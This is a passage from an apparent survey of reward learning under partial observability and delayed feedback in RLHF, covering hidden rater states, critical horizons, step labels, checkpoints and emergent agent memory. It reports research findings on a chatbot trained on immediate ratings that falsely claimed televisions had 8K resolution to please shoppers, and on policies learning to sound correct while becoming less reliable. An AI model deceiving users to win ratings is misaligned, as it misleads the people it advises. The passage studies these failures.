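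The two studies also used different labels and networks. Early and colleagues trained a recurrent network on exact totals, while Tien and colleagues used comparisons to train a network that scored each moment separately. The itch-scratching result therefore doesn't show that a recurrent network would have failed too.

### Feedback along the way

A rater's state can also change as she reads. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone reading a chatbot's answer, whose reaction to the next sentence depends on whether the last one amused or annoyed her. The paper calls her reaction an internal *reward state*. The model has access to the text and her feedback but never to this state.

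The main results rest on strong assumptions. What has happened so far must completely determine the reader's internal state, so the same text always puts her in the same state. The learner must also know a set of candidates that includes the true rule for her internal state and the true reward function. What the environment does next must depend only on its present state and the action. But the reader's internal state can depend on the history in any way, and she can give feedback at several points instead of only at the end.

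Treating the entire history as the present state accounts for a hidden state without losing information, but there can be far too many histories to learn about. With 10 visible states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are up to $40^{20}$, or about $10^{32}$, which is too many for a method to learn separately what follows each one. But if the environment's next state depends only on the present state and action, a method has only $10 \times 4 \times 10 = 400$ probabilities to learn. Kausik and colleagues' methods reduce the work by learning these probabilities separately from the reward. The reward can still be hard to learn if it could depend on the history in many different ways.

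Kausik and colleagues use a combination lock to show what intermediate feedback adds. Suppose a lock has six dials with ten digits each, and a dial clicks if its digit and all the earlier ones are correct. Somebody who can hear every click needs at most 60 tries, ten for each dial. Somebody who learns only whether the lock opens at the end may have to try up to a million combinations. They prove that with feedback only at the end, the number of tries any learning method needs grows exponentially with the number of dials.

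Clicks help only if the learning method can build on them. According to the paper's guarantees, the methods that learn the environment and the reward separately can't do this efficiently, because they treat the reward at each dial as a new problem. A method that links each step's estimated value to the next step's can build on clicks efficiently, even if it takes the whole history as input. Summarising the history can therefore work well when the hidden state updates step by step and feedback arrives often. The practical advice is to use a single network for all steps, so that what it learns about one step carries over to the others.

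Early and colleagues avoided the hardest version of this problem, even though each trajectory had only one label. In Timer, every extra step in the zone changes the total by a point, so a partly successful trajectory has a better total than a failed one. Key is closer to the hardest version because the reward is zero until the agent has done two things in the right order, but the researchers made sure that half of the training trajectories did both.

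An algorithm that learns from comparisons has to choose which two policies the rater compares. Kausik and colleagues choose both from the policies that could still turn out to be the best, and pick the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. If the algorithm instead treated a clear preference for one policy as success, it would learn to pair a good policy with a terrible one.

The hidden state may also be in the world and not in the rater. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a system that has to infer such a state from a series of noisy observations. If $b(s)$ is the probability that the system gives to state $s$, the expected reward of action $a$ is

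$$r_b(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$$

Suppose again that fresh milk is worth 10 to the owner and sour milk −10. A robot that saw the carton come out a minute ago might estimate a 95% chance that the milk is fresh, for an expected reward of 9. If the carton came out three hours ago, the chance might be 20% and the expected reward −6. A memoryless reward model must give both cases the same score.

The inference can also be wrong. A robot that underestimates how quickly milk spoils might put the chance at 60% after three hours, which makes the expected reward 2 instead of −6. It would then try to explain the owner's choices using the wrong beliefs. Zolnouri and Cayci prove a limit on the resulting error in the learned reward. Part of that limit shrinks as the owner makes more comparisons, but another part depends on how accurately the system infers the hidden state, and more comparisons do not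 remove it.

Their proof requires the world to forget its past fast enough for mistakes in the inference to die out. The condition is

$$(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

where $\kappa_P$ measures how much the possible next states overlap when the system starts from different hidden states, and $\kappa_\Phi$ measures how much the observations from different hidden states overlap. Both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. An agent that picks up a key in Early and colleagues' task keeps it for good, while one without a key stays without it until it visits the right place. Their next states don't overlap, so $\kappa_P$ is 0 and the left side is at least 1. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this kind of permanent memory, although learning may still succeed. Zolnouri and Cayci's own experiments used only synthetic data.

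### Tests with people's choices

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used real human comparisons, which they made themselves. Their reward model is a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, which can look directly at any earlier step instead of passing everything along a chain. It scores a clip as

$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. The weights allow for the possibility that a person's choice depends mostly on a few striking moments. The researchers made between 100 and 1,000 comparisons for each task and trained policies on recorded behaviour. The table shows average scores for the mazes and for walking and hopping, and average success rates for the robot arm.

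| Reward used to train the policy | Mazes | Walking and hopping | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward written by programmers | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| Learned, memoryless | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| Learned, LSTM | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Learned, transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |

The transformer did best in all three groups, and its advantage was largest in the mazes. But a memory is not enough by itself. The LSTM, whose design came from Early and colleagues, also has one, yet it did only slightly better than the memoryless model in the mazes and worse than that model with the robot arm.

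The transformer's advantage may not come from learning a hidden state in people's preferences. It also did well when a program made the choices using a memoryless reward, so there was no hidden state to learn. Kim and colleagues suggest that access to the past helped it produce a reward that was easier for the policy to follow, like the funnel in Lunar Lander.

The program and the humans often disagreed about which clip was better. In one maze example, the humans considered which way the robot was heading, and the program did not. The memoryless model and the LSTM did worse with human choices than with the program's, even on some easy tasks, so results from simulated raters may be too optimistic.

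A more direct test of memory was teaching Hopper, the simulated robot that had learned single backflips, to turn over twice in one jump. Rotation speed gives a similar clue in both tasks, but rewarding exactly two turns requires counting them. With 300 human comparisons, the transformer's reward taught the robot to do double backflips, and a memoryless reward did not. This is the best evidence here that people's choices can teach a reward model to use the past, but it comes from one demonstration on one robot and does not show how the network counted the turns.

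Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, give a reason not to read too much into the average scores. Their method has no separate reward model. It learns $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and obtains the reward for a single step by subtraction:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Here $V(s')$ is the expected future reward from the next state, and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. The method adjusts $Q$ until these rewards predict the human choices. The reward depends only on the present state and action, but the method was competitive with transformer reward models on tasks with real human feedback. Much of the transformer's lead over the older memoryless model may therefore come from how the researchers trained the memoryless model, and many standard tasks may not need a memory.

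More recent designs vary. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a shift towards transformers that read whole sequences, on the grounds that people often judge a robot's behaviour in context. Other researchers give the reward model more structure or more detailed feedback. *RLAF* (2025) uses an automaton, a simple program that tracks which subtasks an agent has completed, to choose between pieces of behaviour. Agents learned from these choices to do tasks with a required order. However, the automaton already contains the hidden state, so somebody had to specify the order in advance. The choices also didn't involve human approval.

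People can also mark the important steps in a task. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a feedback system that lets crowdworkers mark steps such as picking up a key before unlocking a door. These marks show progress before the task ends and give more information than simple approval.

*DenseDPO* (2025) compares two generated videos one short segment at a time instead of choosing between them as a whole. In over 60% of pairs, each video was better in some segments and worse in others, so a single choice would have rewarded some segments that the rater liked less. Training worked about as well when an AI model, GPT-o3, chose between segments as it did with human labels. But judging short segments can hide a problem that builds up over time. For example, each segment may look fine by itself even if a glass is full in one and empty in the next without anyone drinking from it.

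## When one verdict must explain many steps

A rater who watches the whole video can notice that the glass has emptied. But a single rating still leaves the problem of credit assignment, or working out which steps led to the rating, and this can be hard even when the model and the rater both see everything. Suppose the household robot takes fifty actions one evening and its owner gives the evening a thumbs down. The log lists all fifty actions but doesn't show which one she minded.

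### How far back a verdict reaches

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) studies sequences in which a learner can read every step but gets only one verdict, at the end. At each point the work is in some condition that matters for the result, such as "on track" or "off track". In a chain of written reasoning, this condition is the meaning of the text so far, since different wordings can express the same claim. Later steps may repair an earlier mistake or introduce a new one, so the condition after an early step predicts the final condition less well as more steps follow.

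Suppose each step has a 3.9% chance of knocking the work off track, and the same chance of putting it back. If one sequence is on track after a certain step and another is off track, their chances of being on track one step later are 96.1% and 3.9%, a gap of 92 percentage points. After ten steps the gap is 44 points, and after 47 steps it is 2.

The number of verdicts needed to detect a gap grows roughly with one over the square of the gap. Emadi therefore uses a measure called the $\chi^2$-divergence, which behaves like the squared gap. In the example, each step preserves $0.922^2 = 0.85$ of it. In general, let $\eta$ be the largest share that can survive one step, and let $\Delta^2$ measure how easy it is to tell a good version of the early step from a bad one immediately afterwards. If $d$ more steps follow before the verdict, only $\eta^d \Delta^2$ is left at most. Ignoring a small allowance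 for error, a learner that has only the verdicts then needs at least

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\eta^{d}\,\Delta^2}$$

of them to tell the two versions apart. The *critical horizon* is the greatest distance at which $n$ verdicts could be enough:

$$d_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\,\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

Emadi's example is a semiconductor factory with 50 stages that tests its wafers only at the end. With 10,000 wafers and a signal strength $\Delta^2$ of 0.2, the top of the fraction is $\ln 2{,}000 = 7.60$. If $\eta$ is 0.85, the bottom is 0.163 and the horizon is about 47 steps, so the final test can't reveal a fault in the earliest stages. If $\eta$ is 0.90, the horizon is about 72 steps, longer than the whole process.

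| Steps between the action and the verdict | Verdicts needed, $\eta = 0.85$ | Verdicts needed, $\eta = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 14 |
| 37 | 2,000 | 250 |
| 47 | 10,400 | 710 |
| 57 | 53,000 | 2,000 |

When $\eta$ is 0.85, ten more steps require about five times as much data, and doubling the data extends the horizon by only about four steps. For a language model, $\eta$ depends partly on how randomly the model chooses its words. More randomness usually makes later steps depend less on earlier ones, which shortens the horizon.

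How much this matters depends on why the signal fades. In the on-track example, later steps often undo the effect of an early one. After 47 steps, the early step changes the chance of success by only 2 percentage points, so a policy loses very little by never learning to get it right. The early step matters far more if nothing can repair a mistake and each later step has a 15% chance of introducing one. The factor is again at most 0.85, but a sequence now always fails if the early step was wrong. Even if that step was right, the sequence has only a 0.05% chance of getting through the next 47 steps, so getting it right is essential but hardly changes the verdicts. The horizon lengthens if the later steps become more reliable. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, 62% of the sequences that were right at the early step would succeed.

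Emadi tested the theory on artificial chains with ten conditions and known values of $\eta$. The signal decayed exactly as predicted, but Emadi had chosen chains for which the formula holds exactly, so this mainly checks the arithmetic. In a more informative test, with 1,000 verdicts for each version of a step and $\eta = 0.7$, a simple classifier identified the version 89% of the time when the verdict came one step later. Its accuracy fell to chance at about 23 steps, close to the predicted limit of 26. Emadi also ran a language model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only to test other parts of the theory. Nobody has yet used these methods to measure $\eta$ in a language model, so we can't yet use the formula to work out how many steps back a verdict remains informative in real reasoning.

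### When the steps add up

An early step can keep its influence. Suppose the owner scores the evening out of fifty, with one point for each action done well, and the robot does each action well half the time. The first action then affects the total as much as the last. The other 49 actions make the total vary by about 3.5 points from evening to evening. Comparing a hundred evenings that had a good first action with a hundred that had a bad one would usually show which was better.

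*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) extended standard reinforcement learning algorithms to learn from total scores, using least squares to estimate what each step contributes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) later proved that learning from totals is at most polynomially harder than learning from step rewards, meaning that the extra data needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps.

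Their proof assumes that the verdict is a sum of step rewards, and that each reward depends only on the present state and action. A hidden state would break this assumption unless the learner's description of the state included it. The true reward function must also be among the candidates that the learner considers. Finally, the training data must have good coverage, which they measure as

$$C = \max_{h,s,a}\ \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

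where $d_h(s,a)$ is how often a trajectory is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, either under the new policy $\pi$ or in the data. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and the data contain random choices. Each action appears half the time, so $C$ is at most 2. But any particular sequence of 20 actions appears only about once in a million trajectories. Earlier analyses often required the data to cover whole sequences. Jia and colleagues showed that covering the individual actions is enough.

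With $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps, a reward model fitted to the totals estimates a policy's average reward with an error of at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails.

This is surprising because errors can cancel out. A learned reward could be 5 points too high at one step and 5 too low at another, and still give the right total. The proof shows why such errors do little harm when many trajectories pass through the same state. Suppose two routes lead into a state, with errors $e_1$ and $e_2$, and two routes lead out, with errors $f_1$ and $f_2$. If the data include all four combinations and every total is right, then

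$$e_1+f_1 = e_1+f_2 = e_2+f_1 = e_2+f_2 = 0$$

so $e_1 = e_2$ and $f_1 = f_2$. Every way in has the same error, and every way out cancels it. The extra points for opening the fridge and the matching loss for closing it are an error of this kind. The learner can't detect them, but they also don't change which evening is best.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how much extra data a learner needs when it sees only one total reward per trajectory. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in an $H$-step task, it needs a number of trajectories proportional to $H^4/\varepsilon^2$. With a reward for each step, the known minimum is proportional to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. A 50-step task would therefore require roughly 50 times as many trajectories with only total rewards, if the constants are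 similar. They proved that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of $H$ in general, even when the learner already knows how the environment works.

Both papers extend their results to Bradley-Terry comparisons, so the results apply to the kind of feedback that RLHF uses if raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Learning from comparisons can require much more data than learning from exact totals when trajectories differ greatly in value. A rater almost always prefers the better of two very unequal trajectories, so her choice reveals little about how much better it is.

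The guarantee is much weaker for language models that choose one token at a time. The state is the whole text so far, so few long texts share a state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering states and actions is essentially the same as covering whole sequences in this case. A model could still benefit from treating texts with the same meaning as the same state, but it would first need a representation of that meaning.

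### When every step has to be right

The owner may not add up points. She may approve of an evening only if nothing went wrong. Ren and Xie studied this case too, where the verdict is a product of step results:

$$R = \prod_{h=1}^{H} r_h, \qquad r_h \in \{0,1\}$$

In a simple version, each step has one right action and one wrong one, and the data again contain random choices. Each action appears in half the trajectories, so coverage is as good as before. But only one sequence in $2^H$ earns approval, as in the combination lock without its clicks. Ren and Xie proved that tasks of this kind can require a number of trajectories that grows as $2^H$. Under their bound, reducing the average shortfall in the chance of success to one eighth takes at least 262,144 trajectories for 20 steps and about 280 trillion for 50.

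If the score were the number of right actions, 21 trajectories could be enough for the 20-step task: an initial one, and 20 more that each change a different action. If somebody labelled every step, one trajectory would be enough, because a wrong action at any step would mean the other one was right. Only the feedback differs among the three cases.

Learning from only the total reward can be exponentially hard even with just two steps. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) constructed a two-step problem for learners that choose which behaviours to try, where the reward depends on $d$ unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as $d^2$ if the learner sees a reward at each step, but exponentially with $d$ if it sees only the total.

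Adding rewards together can hide information that they would provide separately. Suppose a robot has to find the right setting on a panel with many dials. One reward rises as the robot gets closer, and a second falls by the same amount everywhere except at the right setting. Either reward would be a useful guide, but their sum stays the same until the robot happens to find the right setting.

Chen and colleagues also proved that learning from totals takes only about $H$ times as much data as a standard method that uses step rewards, provided a small range of behaviours covers everything the relevant policies might do. Their algorithm estimates the reward and the value of future behaviour together, and treats uncertain options optimistically. Fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail however long training continues, because the policy may settle on behaviour that never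 exposes the reward model's mistakes. This is a reason for caution about RLHF, which usually trains the reward model separately.

| Result | How the steps determine the verdict | Coverage | Data needed with one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Sum of step rewards | Good | Polynomially more than with step rewards |
| Ren and Xie | Sum of step rewards | Good | About $H$ times as much as with step rewards |
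| Ren and Xie | Every step must succeed | Good | Exponential in the number of steps |
| Chen and colleagues | Sum of two step rewards | Poor | Exponential in the number of unknowns |
| Emadi | Condition of the work at the end | Worsens with length | Exponential in the distance to the verdict |

The results are compatible because they concern different problems. Emadi attributes the disagreement with Jia and colleagues to coverage, which gets exponentially worse with length in the processes he considers. But Ren and Xie show that learning can take exponentially many trajectories even when coverage is good, so coverage can't be the whole explanation, and the way the steps combine also matters.

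Emadi's bound also applies only to a learner that judges a step from the verdicts alone. A learner that can recognise "on track" at every step can learn from the verdicts that finishing on track leads to approval. It can then learn from the visible steps that work on track at step 49 usually stays on track at step 50, and so on back to the first step. It never has to detect a 2-point difference in the verdicts. But it must already represent "on track", which may be the latent feature the verdicts were supposed to teach.

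### Labelling the steps

The most direct remedy is to have someone judge each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on about 800,000 human step labels, covering 75,000 solutions to competition maths problems written by a version of GPT-4. Labellers usually stopped at the first mistake. When the reward model chose among many solutions to each of 500 new problems, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time.

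"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested a reward model trained on feedback about each step. On 234 questions from recent maths and science exams, the model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The paper didn't use the step-trained model to train a policy, so the results show only that it was better at choosing between solutions.

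The two reward models had also learned from different solutions, which makes the comparison less reliable. Human labels were too expensive for a controlled test, so Lightman and colleagues used their large reward model to label solutions for training smaller reward models. When the smaller models trained on identical solutions, step labels led to better choices than verdicts at every amount of data. Verdicts from the large reward model also worked better than checks on the final answer, probably because those checks approved solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

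They attribute the advantage of step labels to credit assignment. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so a negative verdict gives little information. If 95% of solutions are wrong, learning that a particular one is wrong gives only 0.07 bits, while learning which of ten steps was the first mistake can give up to 3.3 bits.

Step labels do not always work better than verdicts. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found that both kinds of label led to similar accuracy on school maths. Lightman and colleagues think this is because that study used fewer step labels, since in their own experiments a few step labels did about as well as many verdicts. More recently, Fan and colleagues showed that verdicts alone could train a good step checker.

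Using step labels as rewards for a policy can also cause new problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a reward model may favour steps that merely look plausible, and the policy then learns to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that step feedback can encourage long or unnecessary reasoning unless developers combine it with a constraint on the whole answer.

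Lightman and colleagues' labellers had to recognise mistakes, which takes some knowledge of the intermediate structure. The success of step labels is therefore not evidence that approving only the final result would have been enough.

A program can label steps without this knowledge by having a model continue from each step many times and counting the successes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that these labels can still be less accurate than those from people or a language model acting as judge, although keeping only the labels on which several methods agree can help.

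Jia and colleagues proved that these counts must be used carefully. Suppose a model starts a task with a 50% chance of success. One route gives it a 90% chance whatever it does next. On the other route, a correct final step guarantees success, but the model currently takes that step only 30% of the time.

| Route | Chance after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
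|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90% | 90% | 90% | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Better, if completed correctly | 30% | 30% | 100% | 1.6 | +0.5 |

Rewarding each step by the chance of success after it favours the safe route, while rewarding the change in that chance, called the step's *advantage*, favours the better route, because the changes add up to the final chance minus the starting chance. Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding exact advantages leads to the same best policy as the original reward, while rewarding the chances themselves can lead to a worse one.

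Developers also have to decide how to combine the labels. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent, an average of 99 steps will be right, but the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%. Rewarding the number of right steps can therefore give a high reward to a solution that fails. Lightman and colleagues instead multiplied the steps' estimated probabilities of being correct. But the product is a poor training signal while the policy is weak. At 95% accuracy per step, improving one step raises the chance that all 100 are right by only 0.6% as much as it raises the expected number of right steps. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and gradually moving to the product as the policy improves.

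Emadi checked 50 language-model solutions to GSM8K problems and found eight in which at least 80% of the steps passed an automatic check but the final answer was wrong. In six of the eight, every step passed. The check tested only whether the arithmetic was consistent and could miss a mistake in setting up the problem, so those six cases are better evidence of a weak check than of a problem with adding up the step labels.

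### A few checkpoints, or many more attempts

Inspecting the work occasionally may be enough. A *checkpoint* is a judgment of the work so far, and it shortens the distance between an early step and the next piece of feedback. In the semiconductor example with $\eta = 0.85$, judging the first stage from the final test takes about 17,000 wafers. With one checkpoint halfway through, it takes about 290.

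If the signal fades at the same rate throughout, the best policy in the worst case is to space the checkpoints evenly. With $m$ checkpoints in $H$ steps, the longest gap is then

$$\left\lceil \frac{H}{m+1} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Emadi compared different positions for three checkpoints in an artificial 20-step chain with $\eta = 0.9$. Even spacing gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 for random positions and 0.77 when all the checkpoints were near one end. If the signal fades faster in some places, checkpoints should be closer together there. In a 50-step example where the first eleven steps lose the most information, the best position for a single checkpoint is after step 16.

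Checkpoints need less human time than labels on every step, but the saving has a limit. To stop the amount of data from growing exponentially with the task's length $H$, the number of checkpoints must grow almost in proportion to that length, as $H/\ln H$. Checkpoints can be evenly spaced without anyone knowing which steps matter, but the person judging at each one needs to know what good unfinished work looks like. If the robot's owner checked the kitchen halfway through the evening but looked only at the counter, her judgment still wouldn't depend on the milk.

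Developers who lack this knowledge can collect more attempts from the same starting point. These help less if their results tend to agree. If the correlation between any two attempts is $\rho$, then $W$ attempts are worth

$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, ten attempts are worth 3.6, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than 5. At $\eta = 0.85$, five times as much data extends the critical horizon by about ten steps, so even unlimited attempts from each starting point could not extend it further.

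The cap was lower for the language model on GSM8K. The correlation between attempts at the same problem was about 0.49, and 16 attempts were worth only 2.2 independent ones. Much of this correlation probably arises because some problems are easier than others. Attempts generated separately are independent once the problem is fixed, and we can still compare them to learn which approach to that problem works better. The cap matters more for lessons that should apply to many problems, because new problems help more with those than extra attempts at old ones.

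### Rating after the consequences

A verdict can also come too early. An owner who sees a clean counter and a closed fridge may approve of the robot's work that evening, then find at breakfast that the milk is sour. If she waits until breakfast to rate the work, her rating can reflect the sour milk even though she never saw the robot leave it out.

Waiting to see how advice turns out is often slow, and letting people suffer the consequences of bad advice can be unethical. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated the consequences. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A language model playing the shopper talked to the chatbot and made a choice. A language model then worked out what would happen next, such as whether the new television had the resolution the shopper wanted. The simulated shopper saw this outcome before comparing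 the service with that of another chatbot, and its preference served as the training signal in place of human approval.

The researchers scored the purchase separately from the ratings. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Any other purchase scored the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $800 when the cheapest suitable television cost $600 scored 0.75.

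When the ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while the average outcome fell below zero, meaning that shoppers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the ratings came after the simulated consequences, satisfaction and outcomes both improved, and the chatbot truthfully replied that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. People in an online study also made better choices with this chatbot and were more satisfied with it.

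A chatbot can raise a shopper's early rating with a false claim, because that rating depends on what she expects. Her later rating depends on the television she got. The claim may influence which television she buys, but it can't change that television's resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated consequences can help even if the simulator makes mistakes, as long as it doesn't take the chatbot's claims as facts. The chatbot then gains nothing by making false claims. Systematic mistakes in the simulator could still teach it to give bad advice. Whether a television has 8K resolution is also much easier to simulate than the effects of medical or career advice years later.

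A rater can judge in hindsight without knowing the intermediate steps, but her rating doesn't identify them for the model. By breakfast, other things may have affected the milk, such as somebody else leaving it out overnight or the fridge failing. The owner's rating now depends on the feature she cares about, but it comes longer after the action that caused the problem, so the robot may need more mornings to learn what it did wrong.

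## Whether rewarded agents build their own record of the past

A rating at breakfast can reflect what happened to the milk, but the robot has to act the evening before. If the carton came out at six and the robot must decide at ten, it needs some record of those four hours. Early and colleagues' recurrent reward models learned such a record from labels on whole trajectories, but the researchers then gave it to the agents as an extra input. Other experiments test whether a policy trained on reward alone will build its own record.

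### Keeping a clue until it matters

Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has observed and done up to time $t$. The agent acts on a memory computed from this history, $M_t = f(h_t)$. In a recurrent network, the memory is the list of numbers the network carries from step to step. A language model can instead use its *context window*, the text it can process at once, which may contain earlier observations word for word.

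An ideal memory would hold a *belief state*, the probability of each hidden state given the history. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes learned memories as compressed approximations of it. The robot might need only one number from the belief state, the chance that the milk is sour.

The robot doesn't need to act when it sees the carton at six o'clock, but it must store what it saw then, because a recurrent network can't recover what its memory has dropped. This is hard to learn, because storing the clue brings no reward until a later step uses it, and no later step can use it until the network stores it. Training can start if the random network happens to retain a faint trace of the clue, like the slow drift in the Timer example. The trace is usually fainter when the gap is longer.

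Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, proved that an agent can't do well without such a record in some situations. Suppose that at ten o'clock the robot sees the same carton on every evening, but it should put fresh milk in the fridge and pour sour milk away. If the robot's memory were the same in both cases, it would choose its action in the same way and get one of them wrong. Let $D$ measure how different its memories are on the two kinds of evening, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Then

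$$D \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_1} g} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_2} g}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far the robot's total reward may fall short of the best possible, $\rho$ is the smallest chance that a good policy reaches this decision, and $g$ is the advantage of a right action over a wrong one. The decision comes at time $t_1$ on one kind of evening and $t_2$ on the other, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, as before.

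If the robot always reaches the decision, the right action is worth 10 points more, discounting halves that value, and the robot falls short by at most 1 point, then $D$ is at least $1 - 0.2 - 0.2 = 0.6$. If both kinds of evening are equally common, someone who could read the robot's memory could tell them apart at least 80% of the time. If discounting instead reduced the value from 10 points to 2, the bound would be zero, because a mistake would lose too few points for the robot's good performance to rule it out.

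The theorem applies only if no single action is good enough in both cases, so it doesn't cover the feeding robot, which only had to hold its spoon steady.

A proof that good agents need a memory doesn't show that training will produce one. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts and Bolland (2022) provide evidence that it can. As their recurrent networks learned to predict future reward, the networks' memories became more closely related to the correct beliefs about hidden variables that mattered for the task, and held less information about irrelevant ones. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) also found belief-like representations in a recurrent network that learned to estimate future reward from incomplete information.

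### Maps in the memory of a blind agent

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) placed agents in virtual copies of real houses and gave each one a destination relative to its starting point, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west. An agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the destination.

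The agents had no camera and no sense of touch. Their inputs were the destination, their own position and heading relative to the start, their previous action, and an indicator of when the destination was close. The policy was an LSTM, and nothing in its design resembled a map.

At each step, the agent earned a reward for reducing its walking distance to the destination, minus a small time penalty, and it got a bonus for stopping in the right place. A program calculated the distance along the shortest walkable route, so a step towards a wall could lower the reward if the destination was behind it. The walls affected every reward but never appeared in the agent's input. The agents received rewards only in training, and the researchers tested them in houses they had never visited.

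| Agent | Reached the destination | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| Wall-following rule, told which way to turn | 100% | 46.0% |
| Agent with a depth camera, trained on more houses | 94.0% | 83.0% |

Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, with failures counted as zero. The blind agent almost never succeeded when its memory held only the latest observation. Its performance improved as its memory covered more steps, up to about 1,000, or 89 metres of travel. This test exaggerates the harm of a short memory because the agent had trained with a full one. Agents trained with a short memory did better, but even those trained with 256 steps did not match the original agent.

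The agents had also learned to detect collisions. If an agent tries to move forward and its position hardly changes, it has probably hit something. A probe of an agent's memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the agent's last action had caused a collision. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96% accuracy.

Wijmans and colleagues looked for maps by training a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory. The decoder marked each square near the agent's route as open or blocked, and its training did not affect the agent. The researchers scored each plan by its overlap with the true one, dividing the area common to both by the area covered by either. The average was 32.5%, so if the two areas are the same size, about half of each lies inside the other. For comparison, they moved an untrained network along the same routes and trained a second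 decoder on its memory. That decoder scored 12.5%. The first decoder also used what it had learned about houses in general, such as that a wall often has another parallel to it, but the second could learn this too, so the difference came from what reinforcement learning had put in the memory.

The researchers then copied an agent's final memory into a second blind agent and sent it on the same journey. The second agent took shortcuts, some through places the first had never visited. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, 13 percentage points higher than that of second agents given an empty memory or an untrained network's memory. The copied memory helped equally on the return journey, so it was more than a list of moves to repeat. Because the second agent had been trained to use such memories, the test shows that they contain useful spatial information but not exactly how the first agent used it.

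Decoders had trouble recovering dead-end detours from the agents' memory, which suggests that the agents kept mainly what helped them reach the destination.

Two variations show that the result depends on the training conditions. When the researchers trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorized the shortest routes, succeeded every time there, and failed every time in a new house. It could learn the layout once, so it didn't need to discover it on each journey. With agents that had a depth camera, the evidence for maps was mixed. The decoder did slightly worse with a trained agent's memory than with an untrained one's on the overlap score (40.1% against 42.9%), but better on another measure. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see the doorway may not need to remember it.

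The experiment shows that a reward can teach a policy to record something nobody labelled, but people could not easily supply a reward like this one. Training took about 2 billion steps, and someone who spent four seconds judging each step would need about 250 years. A reward model could do most of the judging, but without the floor plan as input it would have the same problem as the reward model that couldn't see the food. If people instead gave a single thumbs up at the end of each journey, the agent would get much less help in finding its way.

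### What success at many goals requires

The blind agents needed maps partly because they had to reach many destinations. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a *world model* as an estimate of the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The paper proves more generally that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals with several stages, its choices reveal these probabilities.

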